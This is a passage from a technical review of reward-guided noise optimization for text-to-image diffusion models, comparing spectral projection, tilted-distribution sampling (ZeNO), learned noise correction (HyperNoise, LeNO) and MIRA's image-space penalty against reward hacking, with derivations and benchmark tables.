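When the reward was PickScore, both held-out scores ended above their starting values even without a penalty. After 500 updates, though, the run with MPGR scored higher than the run without a penalty on PickScore (0.255 against 0.245), ImageReward (0.59 against 0.52) and HPSv2 (0.303 against 0.288). Keeping the noise Gaussian therefore doesn't always reduce the gain in the reward.

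### Projection onto noise-like spectra

A strong enough reward gradient can overcome a penalty. Hwang and Sung replaced the penalty with exact conditions on the spectrum.

The Fourier coefficients of a real vector come in mirror-image pairs. Keeping one from each pair leaves D/2 complex numbers y_j, which they divide into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies. In every block, they require

Σ|y_j| = 16 · √π/2 ≈ 14.2 and Σ|y_j|² = 16

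These are the expected values for Gaussian noise. The nearest vector that meets both conditions has the same phases as the original, and its magnitudes are

|y_j|_new = c · max{|y_j| − τ, 0}

τ controls how equal the magnitudes in a block are, and c sets their overall size. The two conditions together fix the ratio (Σ|y_j|)²/Σ|y_j|² at 4π (about 12.6), and this ratio doesn't depend on c. The method can therefore find τ first, by sorting the 16 magnitudes and solving a quadratic equation, and then choose c, without an iterative search. On FLUX, the projection takes 0.04% of the running time.

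This projection hardly changes ordinary Gaussian noise. In a million FLUX-sized samples, the cosine similarity between the noise and its projection never fell below 0.988.

#### What the conditions exclude

Together, the two conditions keep every |y_j| at or below 2.68 after projection. MPGR's target for the average magnitude alone would allow a coefficient of 14 if the other 15 in its group were zero.

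The projection reduces the coefficient of the alternating pattern from 25.6 to about 3.8. The new value is above 2.68 because the method stores this coefficient and the one for the mean in a single complex number, but it is still close to the largest coefficients in ordinary noise, which are a little over 3.

However, the conditions do not restrict the phases. If we keep the magnitudes of a projected noise vector but set every phase to zero, the waves all peak at the same place, giving one entry a value of about 227 while the others remain small. This vector meets every condition and has the right length, but its kurtosis is around 40,000 instead of 3. Reward gradients are unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but it shows that a noise-like spectrum doesn't guarantee Gaussian noise.

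#### Projecting the gradient and the noise

The method's main innovation is to project the reward gradient before passing it to Adam. Since the projection preserves phases, the projected gradient has a positive inner product with the original, so a small step along it still raises the reward. The step also spreads the change across frequencies instead of concentrating it in a few, which may let z move further before any one frequency stands out.

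A series of noise-like steps doesn't necessarily add up to noise, because steps in the same direction reinforce each other. Hwang and Sung describe an algorithm that projects only the gradient, and they say that z itself need not meet the conditions. In their experiments, however, they also project z after every update, and an ablation shows that this matters. All the optimized results below used 200 updates on the Aesthetic Score with FLUX.

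| Method | Aesthetic Score (optimized) | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.99 | 0.219 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| DNO penalty | 7.02 | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.70 |
| MPGR penalty | 7.13 | 0.220 | 0.292 | 0.75 |
| Projected gradient | 8.65 | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.77 |
| Projected gradient and noise | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

Projecting the gradient accounts for most of the increase in the reward, but on its own it lowers all three held-out scores. Those scores stay at or above their original values only when the method also projects the noise. Hwang and Sung did not test projected noise with ordinary gradients, so it isn't clear how well projecting the noise alone would work.

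The full method was also much faster, reaching an Aesthetic Score of 7.12 after 60 updates and 70 seconds. The length, DNO and MPGR penalties took 200 updates and 232 to 255 seconds to reach scores between 7.02 and 7.13. Best-of-200 sampling reached only 6.65, although it requires less computation per image because it doesn't need backpropagation.

Part of this advantage may come from the optimizer. The MPGR row has the same held-out HPSv2 and ImageReward scores as the 200-update results in the 2025 paper, which used momentum instead of Adam. Hwang and Sung also ran MPGR with Adam at four penalty weights, but its Aesthetic Score never exceeded 7.10, so switching to Adam alone doesn't eliminate the advantage.

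The penalties can also rise well above 7 with more updates. In the 2025 experiment, MPGR reached 8.44 after 500 updates with an ImageReward score of 0.84, close to the projection method's results after 200. Much of the difference between them is therefore in speed rather than in how high the reward can go before the held-out scores fall.

#### Block size

Block size determines how closely the conditions control individual frequencies. Small blocks exclude strong patterns but alter real noise more, while large blocks allow one frequency to dominate.

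| Block size | Aesthetic Score (optimized) | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.59 | 0.218 | 0.294 |
| 16 | 8.91 | 0.220 | 0.299 |
| 32 | 9.08 | 0.219 | 0.311 |
| 64 | 8.16 | 0.216 | 0.283 |
| 32,768 | 7.88 | 0.211 | 0.262 |

In the last row, a single block covers the whole spectrum. This constraint fixes the length and the average magnitude but allows an individual coefficient as large as 84.7, so the alternating pattern could pass through almost unchanged. The held-out scores were as low as with no constraint. This is stronger evidence for controlling individual frequencies than the comparison of penalties, because only the block size changes.

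#### Other prompts and generators

With PickScore as the reward and 1,000 prompts from T2I-CompBench++, the projection method raised PickScore on FLUX from 0.227 to 0.266, compared with 0.244 for both DNO's penalty and MPGR. The held-out HPSv2 score rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but the Aesthetic Score fell from 5.71 to 5.62. Hwang and Sung describe the lower score as close to the baselines. The fall is small, but MPGR left the Aesthetic Score practically unchanged.

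The method also reached the highest Aesthetic Score on SANA-Sprint, 8.16 against 7.61 for the length penalty, and the three held-out scores stayed within about 2% of their unoptimized values. On SD-Turbo it reached 8.57, about one point more than the penalties. The unoptimized SD-Turbo images in that test had an ImageReward score of −2.28 and an Aesthetic Score of 4.19, well below the Aesthetic Score of 5.65 that Eyring and colleagues reported for the same generator. The increase over those images is therefore a poor measure of the method's benefit, but the comparison with the penalties is still informative.

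Hwang and Sung also checked whether optimization made the images less varied. On FLUX, the Vendi Score, a measure of diversity, rose slightly from 6.42 to 6.97. The images did change as a group, with an FID of 26.8 from the unoptimized images, compared with 14.5 between two unoptimized sets made from different starting noises. Hwang and Sung interpret this shift as a genuine improvement guided by the reward, but FID measures only how much the images changed, not whether people would prefer them.

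## Sampling or learning a distribution of better noises

The constraints described so far apply to one noise vector at a time. But a Gaussian gives every vector some probability density, so strictly speaking only a distribution of noises can be Gaussian. Several recent methods therefore try to draw from a distribution that stays close to the Gaussian but yields good noises more often, instead of searching for the single best noise. ZeNO does this with a random search for each image, while HyperNoise and LeNO train a network that corrects the noise in one pass.

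### The tilted distribution

Let p₀ be the standard Gaussian, and write r(G(z)) for the reward, leaving out the prompt. The tilted distribution is

p*(z) = p₀(z) exp(r(G(z))/λ) / Z, with Z = E[exp(r(G(z))/λ)] for z drawn from p₀

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature λ sets the strength of the tilt. When λ is large, p* is almost the same as p₀, and as λ approaches zero, nearly all the probability concentrates on the noises with the highest reward.

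The exponential form comes from a trade-off between reward and closeness to the Gaussian. For any noise distribution q, the KL divergence KL(q‖p₀) is the average of log(q(z)/p₀(z)) over draws from q. Substituting the definition of p* gives

E_q[r(G(z))] − λ KL(q‖p₀) = λ log Z − λ KL(q‖p*)

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q is p*. So no other distribution with the same divergence from the Gaussian has a higher average reward.

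For example, suppose the reward is linear, r = a·z, where a is a vector of length 1, so that random noises score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.5, p* is the Gaussian shifted by 2a. Its draws score 2 on average, and its KL divergence from p₀ is 2. A FLUX-sized draw has a length of about 256.01 instead of 256, and only its component along a is unusual.

Best-of-N sampling also changes the noise distribution, with a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. Best-of-19 has a divergence of 2 as well, but in this example it scores only 1.84 on average.

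### What tilting the noise does to the images

As Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, proved, drawing z from p* tilts the distribution of images by the same factor if the generator is deterministic. Take any set A of images. The probability that a noise from p* leads to an image in A is

P*(A) = (1/Z) ∫ p₀(z) exp(r(G(z))/λ) dz, over all z with G(z) in A

The exponential depends on z only through the image x = G(z), so all noises that lead to the same image get the same factor. Grouping the noises by image gives

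P*(A) = (1/Z) ∫ p_G(x) exp(r(x)/λ) dx, over all x in A

where p_G is the distribution of images that the generator makes from ordinary noise. The images therefore follow p_G(x) exp(r(x)/λ)/Z.

Suppose 90% of noises give a dull picture with reward 0 and 10% give a striking one with reward 1. With λ = 0.5, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the striking picture's share rises from 10% to 45%.

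Reward fine-tuning has the same ideal result when it penalizes the KL divergence from the original generator. So in principle, a developer could reach that result by choosing the noise differently, without changing any weights. The proof requires that z determines the image, so with an SDE sampler, z must include the noise added at every step. Tilting only the starting noise would give a different distribution.

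### A limit on how far the images can move

The second useful fact is that the images cannot move further from the original distribution than the noise does. For a noise distribution q, let q_G be the distribution of its images. Since G is deterministic, the divergence splits into two parts:

KL(q‖p₀) = KL(q_G‖p_G) + E[KL(q(z|x)‖p₀(z|x))], averaging over images x from q_G

The first part compares the images, and the second compares which noises produced each image. A KL divergence is never negative, so

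KL(q_G‖p_G) ≤ KL(q‖p₀)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. For p* the two sides are equal, because tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of noises that give the same image. So p* is also the closest distribution to the Gaussian among all those that produce the tilted images.

The inequality is useful because the divergence between two image distributions of this size is impractical to compute, whereas the divergence between the noise distributions is sometimes easy to calculate. But a divergence of only 2 would allow a defect that affects 0.1% of images to affect as many as 38.6%. If the reward model gives images with the defect higher scores, the tilt will tend to make it more common.

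### Why a maximized vector has no such guarantee

If an optimizer always returned the single noise with the highest reward, q would put all its probability on one point. Its KL divergence from the Gaussian would be infinite, so the inequality would allow any image.

In practice, gradient ascent starts from a random z, so its results form a distribution. A few small steps may change the Gaussian only slightly, but calculating the divergence from the Gaussian would require the determinant of a huge Jacobian. As the optimizer converges, many starting noises end up at the same peak and the divergence grows without limit. Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, and its divergence is only 5.7 even when N is 800.

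The vector where p* has its highest density is also unlike a draw from p*. In the linear example, this vector is 2a, which has length 2 and is close to all-zero noise for FLUX. An optimizer that holds the length at 256 would end at 256a, with a reward of 256, while draws from p* score about 2. Neither vector looks like Gaussian noise, even though both methods use a property of the Gaussian to constrain the result.

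Adding a penalty to the reward therefore doesn't turn maximization into sampling. A sampler must keep enough randomness to cover the distribution instead of converging on its most probable point.

### ZeNO

Langevin sampling is a standard way to draw from a distribution without knowing Z. It repeats the update

z ← z + s∇log p*(z) + √(2s) ξ, with ∇log p*(z) = −z + ∇r(G(z))/λ

where s is a small step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without a reward, the pull towards zero and the fresh noise balance, and z remains an ordinary Gaussian draw. The reward gradient then biases this random motion towards better images. ORIGEN computes that gradient by backpropagation.

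ZeNO, which Kim and colleagues introduced in May 2026, estimates the direction from scores alone. Each update has five operations:

1. Make 16 perturbed copies of the noise, z_n = √(1 − β) z + √β ε_n, where each ε_n is a fresh Gaussian draw.
2. Generate an image from each copy and score it.
3. Compute u, the average of (r_n − r̄) ε_n, where r̄ is the mean score of the 16 images.
4. Move to √(1 − β) z + √β ε + ηu, using another fresh draw ε.
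5. Rescale the result to the typical length √D.

With β = 0.01, each copy is 0.995 times the old noise plus 0.1 times new noise. z moves towards perturbations that score above average and away from those that score below it. With enough copies, u approaches √β times the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the reward. Like ZeNO, DNO's hybrid estimators work without reward gradients, but they backpropagate through the generator and ZeNO does not.

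#### Weighting the perturbations

ZeNO's update comes from optimal control theory, where the exact direction is the average of the perturbations, weighted by exp(r_n/λ). With only 16 copies, one high score can outweigh all the others. If the best copy scores 0.3 above the rest and λ is 0.05, its weight is about 400 times that of any other copy.

Kim and colleagues replace the exponential with its linear approximation, which gives the simpler weights r_n − r̄. They proved that the error is at most

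e R √Var(r) √dt / λ²

where R limits how far any score can be from the mean, dt is the time step, and λ is at least R. The direction itself shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, so the relative error becomes small when λ is large. One might expect the exact weights to win once there are more samples, but in tests the linear weights reached clearly higher PickScores, and their lead widened as the number of copies grew.

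#### How close ZeNO comes to sampling

For small β, an idealized version of the update is a Langevin step for a tilted distribution. The actual algorithm instead estimates the direction from only 16 images and uses the linear weights. Its last operation also includes a rescaling, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge their proof does not cover.

The chain is also short. After 200 updates with β = 0.01 and no reward, z would still have a correlation of 0.37 with the starting noise. A Langevin sampler draws from its target only once its state is largely independent of its starting point. The reported score is also the best among the noises visited, whereas a sampler would return the last noise regardless of its score.

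The settings also imply a very strong tilt. The average move towards higher reward is about η√β times the reward gradient. Matching this to the Langevin update gives λ = √β/(2η), which is 0.033 for the experiments' η of 1.5. If ZeNO uses scores on the scale the paper reports, a gain of one PickScore point multiplies the density by e³⁰. Randomness in the estimated direction weakens the effective tilt, but ZeNO with these settings is still closer to a search for high scores than to mild reweighting.

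In a two-dimensional test, where sampling is easy, ZeNO came close to the target distribution. The target assigned probabilities of 0.139, 0.673 and 0.188 to three groups of points. ZeNO produced 0.140, 0.700 and 0.160, while gradient-based updates of the same size produced 0.412, 0.384 and 0.204. The gradient-based updates often moved points to a nearby group with a lower reward. This result supports the theory but gives little evidence of how well 200 updates can explore a space with 16,384 dimensions.

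#### Results with one-step generators

Kim and colleagues gave every method 3,200 generator calls per image. The scores below are PickScores, and PickScore was also the reward. Ψ-Sampler is another Langevin method, and like ORIGEN it uses reward gradients.

| Generator | No optimization | Best-of-N | ORIGEN | Ψ-Sampler | ZeNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 20.49 | 22.29 | 21.83 | 22.56 | 22.68 |
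| SDXL-Turbo | 21.65 | 23.08 | 21.50 | 23.35 | 23.43 |
| LCM | 18.53 | 20.65 | 18.83 | 21.11 | 21.53 |

ZeNO had the highest score with all three generators. Ψ-Sampler was close behind but needed extra computation for backpropagation. With HPSv3 as the reward on SDXL-Turbo, Ψ-Sampler scored slightly higher than ZeNO (14.27 versus 14.19), compared with 13.69 for best-of-N and 9.80 without optimization.

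The Aesthetic Score results need more caution. For SDXL-Turbo, the paper lists 5.43 without optimization but 4.65 for best-of-N. Choosing the highest-scoring image cannot lower the average score, so the two figures probably come from different conditions.

Without the reward term, the same random walk stayed at a PickScore of 21.65 on SDXL-Turbo, so random motion doesn't explain ZeNO's gains. Removing the rescaling lowered ZeNO's score from 23.43 to 23.01, and z drifted from its typical length. Restricting every move to the sphere, much like the October 2026 manifold constraint, gave 23.40.

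Best-of-N is easier to run in parallel, so Kim and colleagues also compared the two methods by time on a single graphics card. Best-of-N led at first, but ZeNO overtook it within 100 seconds. Best-of-N levelled off at about 23.20 after roughly 150 seconds, while ZeNO reached 23.52 after 300. Variety among the images, measured by the Vendi Score, fell slightly in the early updates and then held steady.

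### Early networks for correcting noise

ZeNO has to search again for each image. A learned noise correction avoids this by training a network on many prompts and noises to change a random z. After training, a single pass through the network replaces the search.

In an early paper, *Model-Agnostic Human Preference Inversion in Diffusion Models*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) learned a new Gaussian for the starting noise instead of correcting individual noises. They trained its mean and spread for a one-step version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their simpler method, HI, uses one Gaussian for all prompts. The other, PAHI, predicts a separate Gaussian for each prompt from the generator's text embedding, using two small networks with 5 million parameters in total.

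Training compares an image from the learned Gaussian with one from standard noise. If their PickScores are s′ and s, the loss is −log σ(s′ − s), the same formula used to train reward models on human choices. PAHI first learns to output nearly standard Gaussians under a KL penalty, but the later training on PickScore omits this penalty.

PAHI raised the average PickScore from 0.212 to 0.228 and the time per image from 0.062 to 0.067 seconds. Its images beat those from standard noise 94.0% of the time according to PickScore and 75.5% according to ImageReward, though the paper's text gives 98.4% and 70.7% for what seem to be the same comparisons. ImageReward scores also helped determine when to stop training, so they were not a fully held-out check. HI won about 64% of comparisons on each score, which suggests some changes to the noise help with most prompts.

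For a given prompt, PAHI adds the same mean to every noise. It therefore can't fix a problem that arises with one z but not another, and it may make all the images for a prompt share some features. The experiments didn't measure how varied the images were.

*Golden Noise for Diffusion Models* (2024) instead trained a network, NPNet, on pairs of original and improved noises collected in advance and filtered with HPSv2. NPNet adds a small, prompt-derived change to a random noise. Training needs no reward gradients or scoring, but the network can only learn the kinds of improvement that the dataset contains.

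### HyperNoise

HyperNoise optimizes the reward directly. Its network f takes the noise z and the prompt and outputs a change to the noise, so the generator receives z + f(z) instead of z.

Eyring and colleagues build f from the generator. They freeze its weights and add LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices whose product adjusts a larger weight matrix. This lets f use what the generator has already learned about prompts. The final layer of f outputs only the adapters' contribution, which starts at zero, so the generated images are unchanged at the start of training. Since f is about as large as the generator, using it raises the NFE of a one-step model from one to two.

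On SANA-Sprint, adapters of rank 64 and 128 raised the GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.75, while rank 16 reached only 0.71 and rank 8 brought no improvement. An earlier design without the generator's weights had trouble learning to use the prompt.

#### The loss and its KL term

Eyring and colleagues aim for the tilted distribution p* with λ = 1. By the identity given earlier, bringing the distribution q of corrected noises as close as possible to p* means minimizing KL(q‖p₀) minus the average reward. The reward term is straightforward because the gradient can pass from the reward model through the generator to the adapters.

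The KL part takes more work. If z ↦ z + f(z) is invertible and J is the Jacobian of f, the density of a corrected noise is

q(z + f(z)) = p₀(z) / |det(I + J)|

Inserting this and the Gaussian formula into the KL divergence gives the average of z·f(z) + ½‖f(z)‖² − log|det(I + J)|. For Gaussian z, Stein's lemma says that z·f(z) has the same average as the trace of J, so

KL(q‖p₀) = E[½‖f(z)‖² + Tr J − log|det(I + J)|]

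HyperNoise keeps only the first term. Its loss is the average of

½‖f(z)‖² − r(G(z + f(z)))

This is exact if f adds the same vector to every noise, because J is then zero. In general, the omitted terms are small only if f changes slowly with z. If two noises a distance δ apart always receive corrections that differ by at most Lδ, with L below 1, the error is no more than

D(−log(1 − L) − L), or about DL²/2 for small L

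For FLUX, an L of 0.1 allows an error of about 350. Guaranteeing an error below 1 would require an L under 0.0055. These are worst cases and the actual error may be far smaller, but we would need evidence about J to call it negligible. Eyring and colleagues don't enforce a limit on L. They rely on the zero starting point and the penalty, but a penalty on the size of f doesn't directly control how quickly f changes.

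HyperNoise's penalty can understate the true KL divergence when a correction removes variation from the noise. Suppose f(z) = −(a·z)a, which erases the component of every noise along a unit vector a. The corrected noises no longer vary in that direction, so the true KL divergence is infinite, but the penalty averages only 0.5. This extreme case has L = 1 and so breaks the assumptions. Shrinking every entry of the noise by 1% satisfies them, and the penalty is still only about half the true divergence.

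HyperNoise reduced variety somewhat. Across 50 seeds for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, the average DINO similarity between SANA-Sprint's images rose from 0.780 to 0.825, and LPIPS distance fell from 0.608 to 0.592. Some loss of variety is expected even from perfect sampling, because p* favours a smaller set of images, so these figures don't isolate the loss caused by the approximation.

#### The redness test

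To test whether the penalty prevents reward hacking, Eyring and colleagues trained SANA-Sprint with a reward that is easy to exploit. The reward is the red channel minus the average of green and blue, divided by 100, so a solid red image scores highest. They trained on 30 prompts and tested on four others, for a parrot, a dolphin, a train and a car. They used ImageReward, which wasn't part of the training, to check whether the images still matched the prompts.

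HyperNoise made the images redder while keeping them recognizable and their ImageReward scores close to the original level. With direct fine-tuning, the images became unrecognizable as they turned red.

The test clearly separates redness from image content, which is harder to do with a preference model. But the generator can easily change redness within its normal range, since it can make red parrots and red cars. A preference model may also reward subtler flaws that ImageReward would miss.

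#### Results on GenEval

For the main experiments, Eyring and colleagues used ReNO's mixture of four reward models and about 70,000 training prompts, none of them from GenEval.

| Generator | No correction | HyperNoise | Best-of-50 | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.68 | 0.72 | not given | 0.76 |

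HyperNoise achieved between 45% and 57% of ReNO's improvement. On SANA-Sprint it took 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for best-of-50 and 30 for ReNO. The score for object positions rose from 0.41 to 0.51, a larger gain than with older generators.

A correction trained for one-step generation also helped when SANA-Sprint ran for more steps. It raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77 with four steps, but only from 0.71 to 0.72 with 32. On DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts, the one-step score rose from 77.6 to 79.2. The reward models process at most 77 tokens of a prompt, so they cannot reward details that come later.

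### LeNO

LeNO (November 2026) comes from the group behind ZeNO and trains a similar network without reward gradients, so it can use a reward that returns only a number. LeNO also differs in that it keeps each noise at its original length and adds randomness to the correction.

For a noise z and prompt p, the network predicts a mean correction μ(z, p). LeNO then draws

a = ημ(z, p) + σε

and replaces z with z + a, rescaled to the length of z. With σ = 0.2, the random part alone turns z by about 11 degrees. LeNO adds it during training and also when making the final image.

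#### Training from scores

Kim and colleagues train μ with a method they call Local GRPO. For each noise and prompt, they draw 32 corrections, generate the images and score them. The advantage of a correction is

A_i = (R_i − R̄)/s_R

where R_i is its reward, and R̄ and s_R are the mean and standard deviation of the 32 rewards. Training changes μ to make corrections with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. It limits the change in any one update, so that a few lucky images don't determine the result.

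LeNO's direction is closely related to ZeNO's, which also averages perturbations weighted by their scores. ZeNO uses its direction once, while LeNO trains a network to predict the direction for new noises. Because LeNO divides by s_R, a prompt whose images all score almost the same influences the training as much as one with large differences, so the training target is not exactly the tilted distribution that LeNO's theory starts from.

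The size of the random part, σ, also affects learning. When σ was 0.1 or less, the 32 images were too similar for their scores to be informative. Values around 0.2 worked best, and above about 1.2 the gain disappeared because the images were no longer closely related to the original noise.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the network needs z as an input. When they gave it the same dummy noise every time, so that the correction depended only on the prompt, the reward rose a little and then plateaued, whereas it kept rising with the real noise. In a simplified linear model, the benefit of using z as an input is proportional to how much the reward gradient varies between noises. PAHI's correction doesn't depend on z, so it should have the same limitation. Its reported PickScore gain of 1.6 points is larger than LeNO's, but the two experiments used different generators and prompts, and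 PAHI had no penalty during its main training.

#### The KL bound

LeNO's randomness makes it possible to bound the KL divergence without any Jacobian. The proof compares LeNO with the same procedure when μ is zero.

In that case, the corrected noise is z + σε, rescaled to the length of z. Neither z nor ε favours any direction, so the corrected noise doesn't either, whatever its length. Its length is that of a Gaussian draw, so it is still exactly Gaussian.

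Now compare the pairs (z, a) in the two procedures. They have the same distribution of z, and for each z the correction a is Gaussian with the same spread σ but a mean of ημ instead of zero. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Both procedures then turn the pair into a corrected noise in the same way, which by the data-processing inequality cannot increase the divergence. Hence

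KL(q‖p₀) ≤ (η²/2σ²) E‖μ(z, p)‖²

The inequality holds even if different noises end up at the same place, in which case HyperNoise's formula would be invalid. In the earlier example, where the correction erases the component along a, LeNO's random part restores some variation in that direction, so the true divergence is only about 1.15, while the bound is 12.5.

LeNO has a guarantee that HyperNoise lacks, but its bound can be very loose, so its penalty can greatly overstate how far the noise has moved. If LeNO added the same small vector m to every noise, the true divergence would be about 0.48‖m‖², while the bound would be 12.5‖m‖². HyperNoise's penalty would be nearly exact in this case.

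LeNO needs only a small weight on this penalty. With ImageReward as the reward, the average gain was 0.19 without the penalty, 0.25 at a weight of 0.01, 0.14 at 0.1, and 0.01 at 1. The first two gains had uncertainties of about 0.1, so the small penalty may not have raised the reward.

#### Results on SDXL-Turbo

Kim and colleagues trained HyperNoise and LeNO separately for three rewards. Each column below gives the score that the method was trained or run to optimize, except for Golden Noise, whose network came from SDXL without further training.

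| Method | NFE | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 5.34 | 21.93 | 0.76 |
| Golden Noise | 1 | 5.36 | 21.91 | 0.76 |
| HyperNoise | 2 | 5.38 | 21.95 | 0.94 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.46 | 22.72 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-800 | 800 | 5.71 | 22.99 | 1.20 |
| ZeNO | 800 | 5.75 | 23.04 | 1.26 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 800 | 5.95 | 23.18 | 1.42 |
| LeNO with best-of-50 | 100 | 5.95 | 23.19 | 1.44 |

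With one correction, LeNO achieved 71% of ZeNO's gain in PickScore but only 29% of its gain in Aesthetic Score. Making 50 corrected images and keeping the best one matched Ψ-Sampler with an eighth of the generator calls. It also beat best-of-800 on all three rewards, so the corrected noises were a better pool to choose from than random ones.

HyperNoise barely changed PickScore even though it had access to reward gradients, possibly because of the reward's scale. HyperNoise weighs the raw reward against a fixed penalty, and Kim and colleagues kept its default settings when they changed the reward. LeNO standardizes the scores within each group, so a reward with a narrow range has the same influence as any other. On ImageReward, whose scores are more spread out, HyperNoise achieved more than two thirds of LeNO's gain. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training a network on scores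 alone works better than training it with gradients.

To check for reward hacking, Kim and colleagues scored each LeNO model with the two rewards it hadn't been trained on, using 100 new prompts and eight noises per prompt.

| Trained on | Change in Aesthetic Score | Change in PickScore | Change in ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | +0.06 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| PickScore | +0.05 | +0.47 | +0.16 |
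| ImageReward | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.23 |

All the held-out scores rose, as did two measures of technical image quality, MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA, and the images for a prompt remained about as varied as before. But these checks cover only the first 800 of the listed 5,000 training steps. The PickScore model had gained 0.47 points by then, compared with 0.78 in the main results, so later training could have caused problems that the checks missed.

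Applying the correction two or four times in a row brought no clear further gain. The number of corrections therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between LeNO and a full search, at least with this training method, which explores at only one correction.

#### Results on SANA-Sprint

Kim and colleagues also used ReNO's four rewards on SANA-Sprint, where LeNO raised the GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.70 and HyperNoise raised it to 0.71. The two methods scored within 0.01 of each other on most categories, including counting and two-object prompts, but on object positions HyperNoise raised the score from 0.40 to 0.48 and LeNO only to 0.41.

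Eyring and colleagues had reported higher scores for the same generator, 0.70 without a correction and 0.75 with HyperNoise. The two papers' baselines differ by as much as LeNO's whole improvement, so only scores from the same paper are safe to compare.

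## Whether constraining the noise is enough to stop reward hacking

The constraints described so far all act on the noise or its distribution. In *MIRA*, Zhai and colleagues argue that such constraints can't prevent reward hacking, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their method, also called MIRA, penalizes changes in the images instead. Constraints on the noise do leave some reward hacking possible, but the paper's proof concerns a kind of constraint that DNO and the newer methods don't use.

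### The argument for constraining images

Zhai and colleagues show pairs of nearly identical noises that give markedly different pictures for the same prompt. They also prove that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the distribution of images, using a toy sampler that produces a single number. Each of its T steps computes x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t, where θ is above 1 and ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of x₀ is

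KL = θ^{2T}(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^{2T} − 1)) · (z₁ − z₂)²

The factor in front of the squared distance can be as large as we like, because θ can.

For any given θ, however, the divergence goes to zero as the two noises approach each other. With θ = 2, σ = 1 and many steps, the factor is 1.5, so noises 0.01 apart have a divergence of 0.00015. A divergence of 1 at that distance would need a θ of about 141. The proof therefore rules out a single bound for all networks, but it doesn't show that any real network is so sensitive, and the example pictures are better evidence of such sensitivity.

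### MIRA's loss

MIRA minimizes

L(z) = −r(x₀) + β KL[p(x₀|z) ‖ p(x₀|z₀)]

where z₀ is the original noise, p(x₀|z) is the distribution of images that a random sampler makes from z, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This KL divergence is impractical to compute, so Zhai and colleagues replace it in two stages.

They start from the divergence between whole sampling paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between the final images. Each step of the path draws x_t from a Gaussian with a mean μ and standard deviation σ_t. Its score, the gradient of the log density, is s = −(x_t − μ)/σ_t². Apart from a constant, the log density is −½σ_t²‖s‖², so subtracting the log densities of the two paths gives

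½ Σ σ_t² (‖s(x_t|z₀)‖² − ‖s(x_t|z)‖²)

averaged over paths that start from z. MIRA's loss drops the ½, which only rescales β.

The formula requires both scores at the same points x_t, on the path from z. But MIRA's algorithm computes the sum for z₀ once, on the original path, and stores it as a constant S₀. At each update it computes the sum S on the new path and minimizes

−r(x₀) + β(S₀ − S)

Because S₀ is constant, it does not affect the gradient. The term pushes S upwards however large S already is, so MIRA in effect adds a second reward for large score norms and does not pull the new image towards the original.

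A true KL divergence is never negative, but S₀ − S is negative whenever S exceeds S₀. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their measurements to the limited number of samples. That may contribute, but the formula can be negative on a single path, and optimization pushes it in that direction. They leave how closely S₀ − S tracks the true divergence to future work.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, by Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), handles a similar term differently. Their method, Null-TTA, keeps the noise random and optimizes the text embedding that classifier-free guidance uses for an empty prompt. It penalizes the squared difference between the new and old noise estimates at the same latent:

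‖ε_new(x_t) − ε_old(x_t)‖²

Null-TTA's term is zero only if the two estimates agree. MIRA uses the difference between their squared lengths, which is also zero when the estimates have equal length but point in different directions. If two such estimates are at right angles, Null-TTA's term is twice the squared length of either one.

The exact path divergence also weakens MIRA's argument. If only the starting noise changes, the frozen network gives the same distribution for the next step from a given latent, wherever the path began. The terms for all steps after the first therefore cancel, and the divergence is ‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖²/(2σ²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the first step. If the network's output changes smoothly and the sampler draws the later noise at random, nearly identical starting noises give nearly identical distributions of images.

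In their experiments, though, Zhai and colleagues follow DNO and optimize the noise at every step. Each choice of noise then gives exactly one image, and the KL divergence between two distributions concentrated on different single images is infinite. The KL term in the loss therefore only loosely motivates S₀ − S, and experiments have to show whether S₀ − S is useful.

There is some reason to expect MIRA's term to help. On 45 prompts that each name an animal, S fell steadily below S₀ as DNO optimized the noise. MIRA opposes that fall and kept the average of S₀ − S near zero. S may fall because the images are deteriorating, in which case the term counters a symptom of reward hacking. The term may also help by slowing the rise in reward. When Zhai and colleagues optimized for dark images, a larger β gave lower rewards and higher CLIPScores, and they note that stopping early has the same two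 effects.

### MIRA-DPO

MIRA-DPO extends the method to rewards without gradients. It starts from two noises, generates an image from each and uses the reward only to decide which image wins. With d = S₀ − S for each noise, it then minimizes

−log σ(βd_winner − βd_loser)

where σ is the logistic function. The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of outputs, which uses the log ratio between the new and original model's probabilities as an implicit reward.

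Minimizing this loss raises d for the winner, whereas MIRA lowers it. The winner's gradient contains no information about why its image won. In ordinary DPO, both outputs come from the same weights, so making the winner more probable can teach the model something general. Here each noise is updated separately, and the reward determines only whether its d rises or falls.

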